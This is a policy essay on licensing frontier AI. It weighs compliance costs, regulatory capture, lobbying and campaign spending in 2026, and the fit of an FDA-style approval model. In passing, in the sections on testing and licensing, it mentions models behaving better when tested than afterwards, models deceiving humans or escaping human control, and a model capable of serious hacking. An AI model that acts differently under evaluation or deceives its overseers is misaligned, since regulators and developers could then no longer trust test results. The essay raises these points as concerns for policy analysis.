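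Chinese competition also limits how much an American licence could help American incumbents. If the law bound only American laboratories, their cheapest rivals would avoid its costs and delays. The leaders would gain a protected market only if the government also kept customers from using Chinese models, which is much harder once the parameters are public. According to Hot Air, such a ban is the eventual aim. A proposal for one would be better evidence of protectionism than a proposal for testing.

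### What compliance costs

Published estimates mostly concern duties much lighter than a licence. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examined a Commerce Department proposal that would have required developers of the most advanced models to file quarterly reports with the government. The department expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of the 15 companies it thought the rule might reach. At $100 an hour, that is about $33,000 per company. Trade associations called this far too low, and the head of a payments company guessed between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Even the highest of these figures would be less than 2 percent of the invented start-up's revenue.

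Such estimates are unreliable and can be too low or too high. Rinehart cites a federal audit that found one agency had understated a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million, while another had overstated its own by more than 12 million hours. He also asked three AI models to estimate the hours for the reporting rule, but their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140, too wide a range to be much of a check.

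A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that a quality-management system under the EU's AI Act would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Those figures are for companies with high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants. The study predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it offers little evidence about frontier developers' costs.

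Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to wait for approval. Their penalties are easier to compare than the cost of complying. A California Legislature analysis puts SB 53's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York allows $3 million for repeated violations and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

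The kind of oversight that Amodei now proposes would cost far more. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, four times the revenue of the start-up in the example. Anthropic chose this arrangement for a very large company, and a smaller one might need much less. Still, the gap between $33,000 and $200 million suggests that the entry-barrier argument is weak against reporting laws but serious against laws that require continuous inspection.

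### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

The best evidence that compliance costs can concentrate a technology market comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies to businesses of almost every size and which the EU began to enforce in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside suppliers for advertising, analytics and similar services. A week after enforcement began, use of these suppliers for visitors from the EU had fallen by 15 percent. The websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Christian Peukert and colleagues also found that Google lost less business than its rivals and gained market share.

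The GDPR's overall effect on concentration was gone by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Apps did worse. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

These studies support the claim that a rule can favour incumbents, but not the claim that incumbents must have wanted it. Large American technology companies lobbied to weaken the regulation before it passed. Part of the effect may have come from websites' fear of being held responsible for a small supplier's mistakes, rather than from the supplier's own costs. A licence for frontier AI could create the same fear among business customers, or reduce it if small developers could show them an official approval. A frontier law would also cover far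 fewer companies, so the comparison depends on which companies lawmakers choose to include.

### Size thresholds

Supporters reply that small companies can be exempted. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places further duties on their developers only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies are large enough. The FRONTIER Act would apply its assessor requirement only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The $10 million bill in the example would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, and the start-up would pay nothing.

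This is a good answer as long as the threshold stays in the right place. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks objected to Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, because it defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 operations. He said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks estimates that leading models now use about 100 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Amodei answered that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies".

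The difference matters a great deal to a company that trains with investors' money. *SB 53 FAQs*, written by supporters of the California bill, put the cost of a training run at its threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars, which they considered out of reach for an early start-up. If that run cost $80 million, spending $10 million on compliance would add an eighth to the cost. A run at 10^25, a tenth of the size, would cost around $8 million, and the same compliance spending would more than double it. Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25 could burden companies well behind the frontier, unless the law also exempted them based on revenue or spending.

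Any fixed threshold also needs updating as computing gets cheaper. Under SB 53 this is slow, because a state department recommends changes to the definitions each year from 2027 but the legislature has to pass them. New York's regulators can write rules themselves, which is faster but gives companies an ongoing reason to lobby them. Other clauses can make a law cover cheap models directly. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes an early text of the RAISE Act that covered models made by distillation, which transfers a larger model's abilities to another model, once the computing cost passed $5 million.

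Phasing in the duties would soften the jump in costs for a company that grows past the line.

Exempting small firms does not answer the charge that the leading companies want to restrain competition among themselves, because a cartel doesn't need the small firms. The American Conservative compares Amodei's plan with one that Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, promoted during the Depression to organise American industry into cartels. Swope's plan applied only to companies with at least 50 employees. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver of competition law so that laboratories can discuss safety, and an agreed slowdown would also let them spend less on competing with one another.

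Sacks says the two leading companies can slow down without permission, which is true if each acts alone. But he also suggests that they "agree not to build" superintelligence, and competition law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. A waiver from that law would be harder to abuse if a government official attended the companies' meetings, the minutes were published, and discussion of prices or customers was banned.

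### What the companies' support proves

A company might ask for mandatory testing because it fears a catastrophe or because it fears its competitors. Amodei worked on AI risk in 2016, years before he had a company to protect, and the writer thezvi, a critic, accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that several of Anthropic's decisions were costly. Amodei's own examples include delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Critics emphasise Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to stop development if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. None of these decisions establishes why the company wants a particular clause in a particular bill.

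The details of the bill are better evidence of whether it protects the leading companies. Testing the most capable models for help with biological weapons has an obvious safety purpose, whoever benefits commercially. A closed list of assessors, or a threshold that never rises, would protect incumbents without making anyone safer. Amuse on X proposes that Congress publish waiting times, require written reasons for a rejection, and decide whether a developer may take valid test results from one assessor to another. None of these measures would weaken a safety test, so a leading company that lobbied against them would need to explain why.

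Stanciuc (2026) reports, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that Sacks complained the draft would reach too many companies, that safety advocates complained it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic agreed to revise it. Both complaints could be right, since a law can impose paperwork on many developers and still leave the government unable to stop the most powerful ones.

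## The case that industry influence makes the rules too weak

Critics of corporate lobbying think a leading company can do just as well under weak rules or none, so it doesn't need heavy rules to protect its position.

A weak licence would leave the public worse off, because people would wait for tests that never caught a dangerous model. In the worked example above, the company loses even more from the wait than the public does, so it would prefer no licence to a weak one. It might still accept a weak federal law if that law preempted, or overrode, stricter state laws.

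### What policy specialists feared in 2024

In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews for the study he wrote with colleagues. He spoke to a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including four in the EU and Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed the interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

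| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research through money or computing power | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or choosing which to release | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
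| Media capture: shaping news coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees feared industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to hold back competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Most also did not think companies had captured American AI policy yet. There was little to capture at the time, since neither the United States nor the EU was enforcing any rules for general-purpose models.

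The counts measure how many specialists thought a channel important, not how much it changed any rule. The sample was not random, and the researchers found some interviewees through people they knew. They also interviewed no one from the developers, so the study lacks the developers' explanation of what the lobbying was for. Only four interviewees considered donations important, and this is the study's most clearly outdated finding.

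### What 100 news articles can show

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count such tactics in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for about ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. From their notes and earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and medicines, they listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, ranging from bribery and lobbying to sponsoring events and exaggerating what AI can do.

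Two members of the team then read each of 100 articles and marked the mechanisms they found. They took 25 articles from their own collection and 75 from Reuters' coverage around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025.

The team found 249 instances. Attempts to shape public debate and research were the most frequent kind, followed by companies ignoring or stretching existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The most common justification, which appeared in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

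These numbers depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles in the team's own collection, which it had built around capture, but in only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had no mechanisms in common in another 35.

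A larger problem is that the list includes conduct that may never affect a rule. If capture requires a policy outcome against the public interest, many of the 249 instances are only attempts at influence. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs, so their call to treat it as an emergency goes further than their data. Like the interviews, their study found that companies put much of their effort into deciding what the argument will be about.

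### From a conversation to a rule

Influence is probably strongest before a bill exists. One of Wei's interviewees called this potentially the most important stage, because it determines what the draft law looks like. Anthropic wrote a draft bill itself, which it agreed to revise after the draft leaked in October. If the draft had stayed private until a senator introduced it, its weaknesses might have been harder to remove.

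Companies can also hire people who know how the rules are made. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the French developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. He didn't get everything he wanted, since the final Act covers general-purpose models. In Washington, a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The most serious risk, and the hardest to detect, is that an official does a favour in the hope of a job, and neither case proves that this happened.

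Research funding is a slower form of influence. Large technology companies sponsor the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and many of its organisers and participants have worked for them. One of Wei's interviewees recalled asking a small group there, all critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large share had. The conference still accepted Birhane's paper. Funding is more likely to affect which questions researchers study, especially when they need a company's computing power. A company can also fund academics who already agree with it, which makes their view more prominent without changing anyone's mind.

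Direct lobbying has produced at least one looser rule, though it concerned chip exports rather than AI models. Nvidia needs government permission to sell its advanced chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 2026, officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Whether the result harmed the public depends on one's view of selling chips to China, and members of both parties now want to tighten the controls.

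Companies may sue if lobbying fails. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a lighter law based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

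### Lobbying budgets

Anthropic spent at least $50,000 on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, while Meta spent $5.1 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). AI labs have since started to catch up with older technology companies. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly double what it spent in the same period of 2025, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple what it had spent. These figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*.

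OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent a record amount on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives $2.11 million for Anthropic, $1.53 million for OpenAI and $2.15 million for Nvidia, which uses a different accounting method. Nvidia's annual spending had already risen from $640,000 in 2024 to about $6 million in 2025. Google still regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

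Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent about 50 percent more on lobbying than OpenAI, although Anthropic asks for binding rules more often. A filing lists the bills that a company discussed, but Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that this isn't enough to tell whether the company supported or opposed each provision. The totals are better evidence of access than of a company's position. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023.

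### The campaign of 2026

Campaign money is easier to sort by position. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of the candidates. The two dominant networks were Leading the Future, which wants a single, light federal framework that would override state laws, and Public First, which wants stricter oversight and would let states keep their own rules. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* describes the donors.

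| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main AI donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million for |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

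The win rates are weak evidence of which side persuaded voters, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its largest expenditure in the general election was more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Some of the industry-funded ads were not about AI. One quoted by the news syndicator ArcaMax praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies.

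The clearest test was Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. A supporter argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him well known, and that he came within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks may have helped him, but Public First's $15 million must have helped too. Other politicians could conclude from the race that sponsoring an AI law attracts millions of dollars in attacks, or that such attacks may backfire.

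The money also did not reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. The group also supported Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-authored the FRONTIER Act, a bill whose original text would stop states from adding certain duties for developers. But Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* quotes the group's praise for "proven legislative champions", which suggests that it was rewarding views he already held.

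Since the election, Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has been rewriting the bill to preserve stricter state laws, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. If money were the main influence on the bill, we would expect it to be moving toward overriding those laws.

The networks' finances are also hard to follow. Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025, while its main committee reported $50.3 million (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The network includes a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. In May the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, filed a complaint against two of the network's committees. It alleged that they had hidden whom they were paying by sending over $10 million to two new Delaware companies (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026).

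### Losing elections and still blocking a law

Opponents of a federal licence can block it even after losing many races. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, but most bills need 60 votes, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Leading the Future's spokesman also pointed to the 60-vote requirement after the election. Until a law passes, federal policy rests mainly on the accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with Trump encouraging "self-policing".

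However, deadlock gives the industry only half of what it wants, because states remain free to act. An earlier attempt to suspend state AI laws could not get even 50 votes in the Senate, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, and in November Democrats took full control of six more state governments. A company that fears 50 different state laws may prefer a single federal law, even one that imposes real duties. This gives supporters of strong rules something to bargain with.

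### Companies on opposite sides

In the campaign, the network that wanted stricter rules reported spending more than its opponents, so the head of a group that campaigns for AI safeguards was wrong to tell Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies and executives, and argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. That argument applies to both sides, but the total doesn't measure the push for weak rules because it includes Anthropic's money.

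Even one company may not have a consistent position. OpenAI's president, Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future and had planned to give as much again, but withdrew after OpenAI's employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that OpenAI's strategist has described going state by state as "reverse federalism", while the network Brockman helped fund was trying to override the states.

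Both fears about capture could therefore be justified, but for different companies. Anthropic might get rules that only large developers can afford, while Andreessen and his allies might get exemptions or delay. The rivalry gives officials some protection because each side has a reason to expose the other's weak arguments, but much less protection on questions where the companies agree.

### When industry knowledge helps

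The companies' defenders reply that a government can't write sensible rules for frontier models without help from the people who build them. Wei and colleagues accept this, but companies usually combine useful facts with arguments that serve their own interests. One interviewee remembered a cryptocurrency exchange that sent former senior officials to a congressional hearing, where they mixed real expertise on cybercrime with points that suited the company.

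Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a required test wrongly fails a third of safe models, and asks for a different one. The change would help the developer, but the developer may also be right. The difference between expertise and capture here depends on whether anyone independent could show that the developer was wrong. If the developer hands over its data, the regulator's engineers repeat the test, and outside researchers can criticise the replacement, the public gets a better test. If the regulator agrees because nobody on its staff can run the test, it can't tell whether it is fixing the test or doing the developer a favour.

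What a company withholds is another clue. Wei's interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4, its 2023 model, than about earlier ones. A company that asks officials to trust its knowledge while withholding the evidence deserves less trust. A company that shares its expertise honestly should also sometimes say things that hurt its own interests, such as revealing a danger the regulator had missed. If every change a company suggests makes the rule lighter, officials have reason to be suspicious.

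Technical staff inside government would make such checks possible, but it matters who pays them. Companies have helped fund technical advisers in Congress, and a former congressional staffer told Wei that extra expertise made offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Those advisers may have prevented bad laws or weakened good ones. Publicly funded experts would remove some of that doubt.

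Wei and colleagues also recommend earlier access for outside groups and stricter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government. The limits could discourage engineers from joining the government, and consulting more people takes time, which matters when new models appear every few months.

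## The case that licensing fits AI badly and moves too slowly

A licence could be the wrong tool even if the companies had no influence over the agency. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Mythos, from general release because it was so good at hacking. Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, took the danger seriously and thought leaving AI companies alone was unlikely to work. But in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* he rejected a licensing agency modelled on the FDA, because he could not see how one body could deal with so many kinds of risk. Other critics doubt that officials could tell in advance which models are safe, or decide before their answer was out of date.

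### What makes approval work for medicines

Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that let the FDA do its job and ask whether frontier AI meets them.

A licensing regulator has to be able to identify the product it approves. In medicine the product is a molecule, and the law defines when one counts as new. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so doctors can pool their experience of it. A frontier model has no such clear boundary. Its developer or a customer can change what it does by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples) or by connecting it to software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adds that developers adjust their existing models almost every week. Requiring a new approval for every change would give the regulator far too many applications, but requiring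 none would let a company win approval for a harmless version and then alter it.

The regulator also has to know which firms to watch. Drug companies are easy to find because trials are expensive and a company must identify itself to get a patent. Frontier model developers are just as easy to find, but the businesses that build products on their models are harder to track. These businesses may add or remove safeguards, yet they often lack the information to test the result properly. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms. Frontier AI has so far been such an industry because training is expensive. If they are right, a licensing regime would be harder to run with more of the newcomers that critics of licensing want to protect.

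Measuring the risk is even harder. Many medicines strain the liver, so drug regulators have standard tests for liver damage and can estimate from large trials how often it will occur. Nobody can put a reliable probability on most of the harms feared from frontier AI, and there may be harms that nobody has thought of. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Like bank stress tests, it covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than afterwards.

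Some harms depend on facts that no test of the model could reveal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a persuasive email, which could be honest marketing or an attempt to steal passwords. The model lacks the context to distinguish the two, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences elsewhere, for example in the software that scans incoming mail. This is sensible for fraud, where society can survive some successful attempts, but less reassuring for biological weapons, where one success might kill a great many people.

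*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further. It argues that developers can't predict or eliminate their models' false statements, so a government certificate would provide "at most a false sense of security". But an agency could test for a few dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-protected computers, without certifying that a model never makes mistakes. Anthropic recognised that ability in Mythos before releasing it, and companies including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase took the finding seriously enough to join Anthropic's effort to repair vulnerable software.

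Even good tests are of little use if the regulator can't see whether the company ran them. Drug trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and a registered product, so they are hard to hide. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers and keep poor records or none. Medicine has problems here too after a drug is approved. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

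Finally, the regulator has to notice when somebody develops a product without permission. Secretly selling a new medicine on a large scale is difficult, partly because insurers pay only for products they recognise. Training a frontier model is also hard to hide for now, because it takes so much computing power that the owner of the data centre could report it. Training methods that need less computing power would weaken this check. An American agency also has no authority over a laboratory abroad.

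In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, describes an unlicensed radio station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic. He expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy, because anyone can download an open model and alter it. The comparison is weaker for the most capable models, which nobody can train with equipment that fits in an attic. But Ball estimated in 2025 that the cost of any given ability falls roughly tenfold in a year. Licensing frontier models might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability without preventing it, and the value of the delay would depend on whether hospitals, banks and governments used it to prepare.

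### Learning before licensing

Carpenter and Ezell consider the most serious of these obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established signs that a model could cause a catastrophe. They don't conclude that approval is impossible. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The 1906 law let officials act against most medicines only after they were on sale, and Congress did not require proof that a drug worked until 1962. By then, scientists had learned how to run better trials.

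AI regulation could develop in the same way. Officials would learn how to define a model through registration, incident reports would show them what goes wrong, and testing would show which results predict harm. Different countries could try different rules without necessarily all adopting the weakest. European drug regulators, for example, once demanded less evidence than the FDA but moved towards its standards.

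Carpenter and Ezell admit the weakness of learning by experiment, which is that the worst harms could happen before the lessons are learned. The approach therefore appeals most to people who expect a series of small accidents before any large one.

### One agency with too much to do

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, ask whether complying with a proposed rule would reduce the harm it targets, and whether anyone could comply. On the second question, they find that a safety standard is hard to write for a model that people can use for almost anything. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same research, adds that licensing would need a dedicated agency, criteria for applicants and testing standards, which would take months or years to set up. It also warns that the burden could impede useful safety research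 by people with few resources.

The first question leads Guha and colleagues to doubt that a licence is the best defence against biological weapons. In 2023 a widely reported exercise at MIT found that chatbots could point students without scientific training towards dangerous viruses. Guha and colleagues got much the same pointers from Wikipedia. They suggest that if capable laboratories and suppliers of raw materials are scarcer than open models, controlling the laboratories and suppliers may work better. The Wikipedia comparison is now weak evidence, because the chatbots in the exercise were much less capable than today's. The point about laboratories and suppliers is still good, although a government could control them and license models as well.

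According to Stanford HAI's brief, many of these problems also affect registration, disclosure and audits. For example, an agency that can't define a frontier model can't decide who must register one. But a licensing mistake can keep a company's product off the market, which is more serious than the extra paperwork caused by a registration mistake.

Ball objects to the power a licensing regime would hold as well as to its competence, calling it "too deep a concentration of power over too fundamental and diffuse a technology". Most warnings about capture concern AI companies, but Ball also expects pressure from people whose work AI threatens. Lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies are already influential in American politics. If one agency could hold back any frontier model, each group could ask the agency to make AI less useful in the group's field, for example by requiring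 a licensed professional to check the output. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such disputes in the open.

He also doubts that Congress would pay for a competent regulator. The Commerce Department office that enforces chip export controls had bipartisan support, yet in 2025 it was still short of money and using outdated computer systems.

Congress could answer part of this objection by letting the agency refuse a model only if the model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, or could escape human control. A lawyers' association would then have little to lobby for. The objection is stronger against a general Department of Artificial Intelligence like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill. Narrower powers would not solve the funding problem, however, and an underfunded agency with a veto would make companies wait.

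A court challenge could add to the delay. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the constitutional right to free speech may give a model's algorithms or outputs some protection but does not rule out regulating them. The agency would also have to follow administrative law procedures.

### Why detailed rules go out of date

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) shows how quickly a threshold based on training computation can become outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold was a rough way to cover the next generation of models, on the assumption that more training made a model more capable.

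That same month OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Such a model does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer, so part of its ability comes from computing power used after training, which the threshold does not count. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Other leading developers soon adopted the same approach.

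Counting the operations has also become harder. Refining a model after its initial training once took about 1 percent of the total computation, but by mid-2025 observers estimated the share at 10 to 20 percent. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the computation that produces artificial training data, or the part of a failed run that the company repeats. If two states decided differently, the same model could need permission in one but not the other. Companies would also have a reason to arrange their training to keep the total just below the threshold.

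A fixed threshold can therefore miss a small model with dangerous abilities or cover too many ordinary ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful models will probably exceed any threshold set today, so covering too many ordinary models may become the more common error.

Requiring licenses for models that show dangerous abilities would give companies a reason not to look for those abilities. Under the Sanders-Casar bill's ban on systems that can deceive humans, a developer could lose its product by studying deception carefully, or it could skip the test and say it had found nothing. To prevent this, a regulator would need to run the test itself or require developers to run it.

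A law can avoid some of this detail by stating a principle and leaving the method open. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a requirement that systems "should be safe and secure" with one that prescribes a particular test. The specific rule is easier to obey and enforce, but it goes out of date quickly and encourages companies to tick boxes. The principle can still apply after the technology changes, but it costs more to enforce and leaves companies less sure what they must do.

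Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts watch closely how companies apply them, and adding rules as knowledge improves. One of their stated assumptions is that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can still judge whether a company's practices are adequate. Another is that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty, which is more plausible for OpenAI than for a start-up with nine months of cash.

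Broad principles are also riskier in a licence than in a law that doesn't require prior approval. If the only requirement is that a model be safe, the applicant can't tell what evidence will be enough, and a friendly official can approve almost anything. A court or a journalist can check the decision against a precise rule.

### What a review would cost in time

Suppose the most capable model holds the lead for seven weeks before a rival finishes a better one. The table compares a 30-day review with a ten-month review, the kind associated with medicines. It uses the invented figure from the earlier example, in which three months of waiting cost the public $2 billion per model, and assumes the cost rises steadily with time.

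| | 30-day review | Ten-month review |
|---|---|---|
| Better models finished during the wait | None | Six |
| Time left in the lead if rivals don't have to wait | 19 days of 49 | None; a rival took the lead about eight months earlier |
| Net effect on the public, per model | Gain of $4.5 billion | Loss of $1.5 billion |

With these numbers, a review does more good than harm only if it takes less than about eight months.

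How much a delay hurts a company depends on whether its rivals wait too. If every developer faces the same ten-month review, each new model still leads the market for seven weeks, but ten months later. The public waits longer for better models, but the companies keep their relative positions. If only American companies wait, their customers can turn to foreign models that are several generations newer. This is why critics who worry about China care so much about delay, and why a licence would work better with international agreement.

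Licensing could also delay updates. If a developer improved its model every week and each change needed a 30-day review, about four changes would be waiting at any time. Some might fix security flaws, and users would remain exposed to those flaws until the review ended. The regulator could exempt some changes from review, but it would then have to specify which ones.

Starting the review during training, as Salvador proposes, would shorten the wait after the model was finished. It would also require enough expert staff to follow several companies at once. The ten-month figure doesn't include the tests a company has to run before it applies.

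### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company, so that the law would not have to define a model. In their example, the law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. The company would report regularly on new dangers in any of its systems, and before any decision that might greatly increase the risk. These duties would apply whether the company called a change a new model or an update.

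Supporters of regulating the whole company compare AI developers to banks. Careless management can quickly make a bank's safe products risky, whereas a pill that has already shipped does not usually become more dangerous when its maker changes its procedures. An AI developer that fails to guard its research secrets or check its staff can cause harm without releasing anything. Rules for the whole company can cover these failures, as well as the interaction of several models that would each be safe alone.

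This approach solves the problem of identifying a product better than the problem of measuring risk. The regulator still needs to know what a dangerous result looks like and whether the company is reporting honestly. A developer could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, although courts and bank regulators have ways of treating related firms as one. More seriously, dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less than $1 billion, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this.

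Their proposal also leaves open how strict the rules should be, from publishing information to the constant inspections and operating licences that nuclear plants face. A government could therefore regulate companies and still require a licence, so the proposal is more an alternative to model thresholds than to licensing.

### Private certification

In his 2025 paper, Ball proposes that government license private bodies to certify developers. Each body would write its own safety standards and audit its clients every year. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

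Competition between these bodies is supposed to produce better and cheaper methods than a single agency would. It could also lead developers to choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that a careful company would have a reason to avoid a lax body, because all its clients would lose their legal protection if the government withdrew its licence for negligence. But officials might hesitate to withdraw the licence of a body that had certified most of the industry, since this would expose every client to lawsuits because of one client's failure.

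Private bodies could hire specialists and change their standards faster than a government agency, but they would have no better science for measuring catastrophic risk. A reckless developer could also stay outside the scheme and accept the risk of losing in court. By April 2026 Ball was recommending a milder combination of public disclosure, government testing for national security risks, and private groups to check companies' safety claims.

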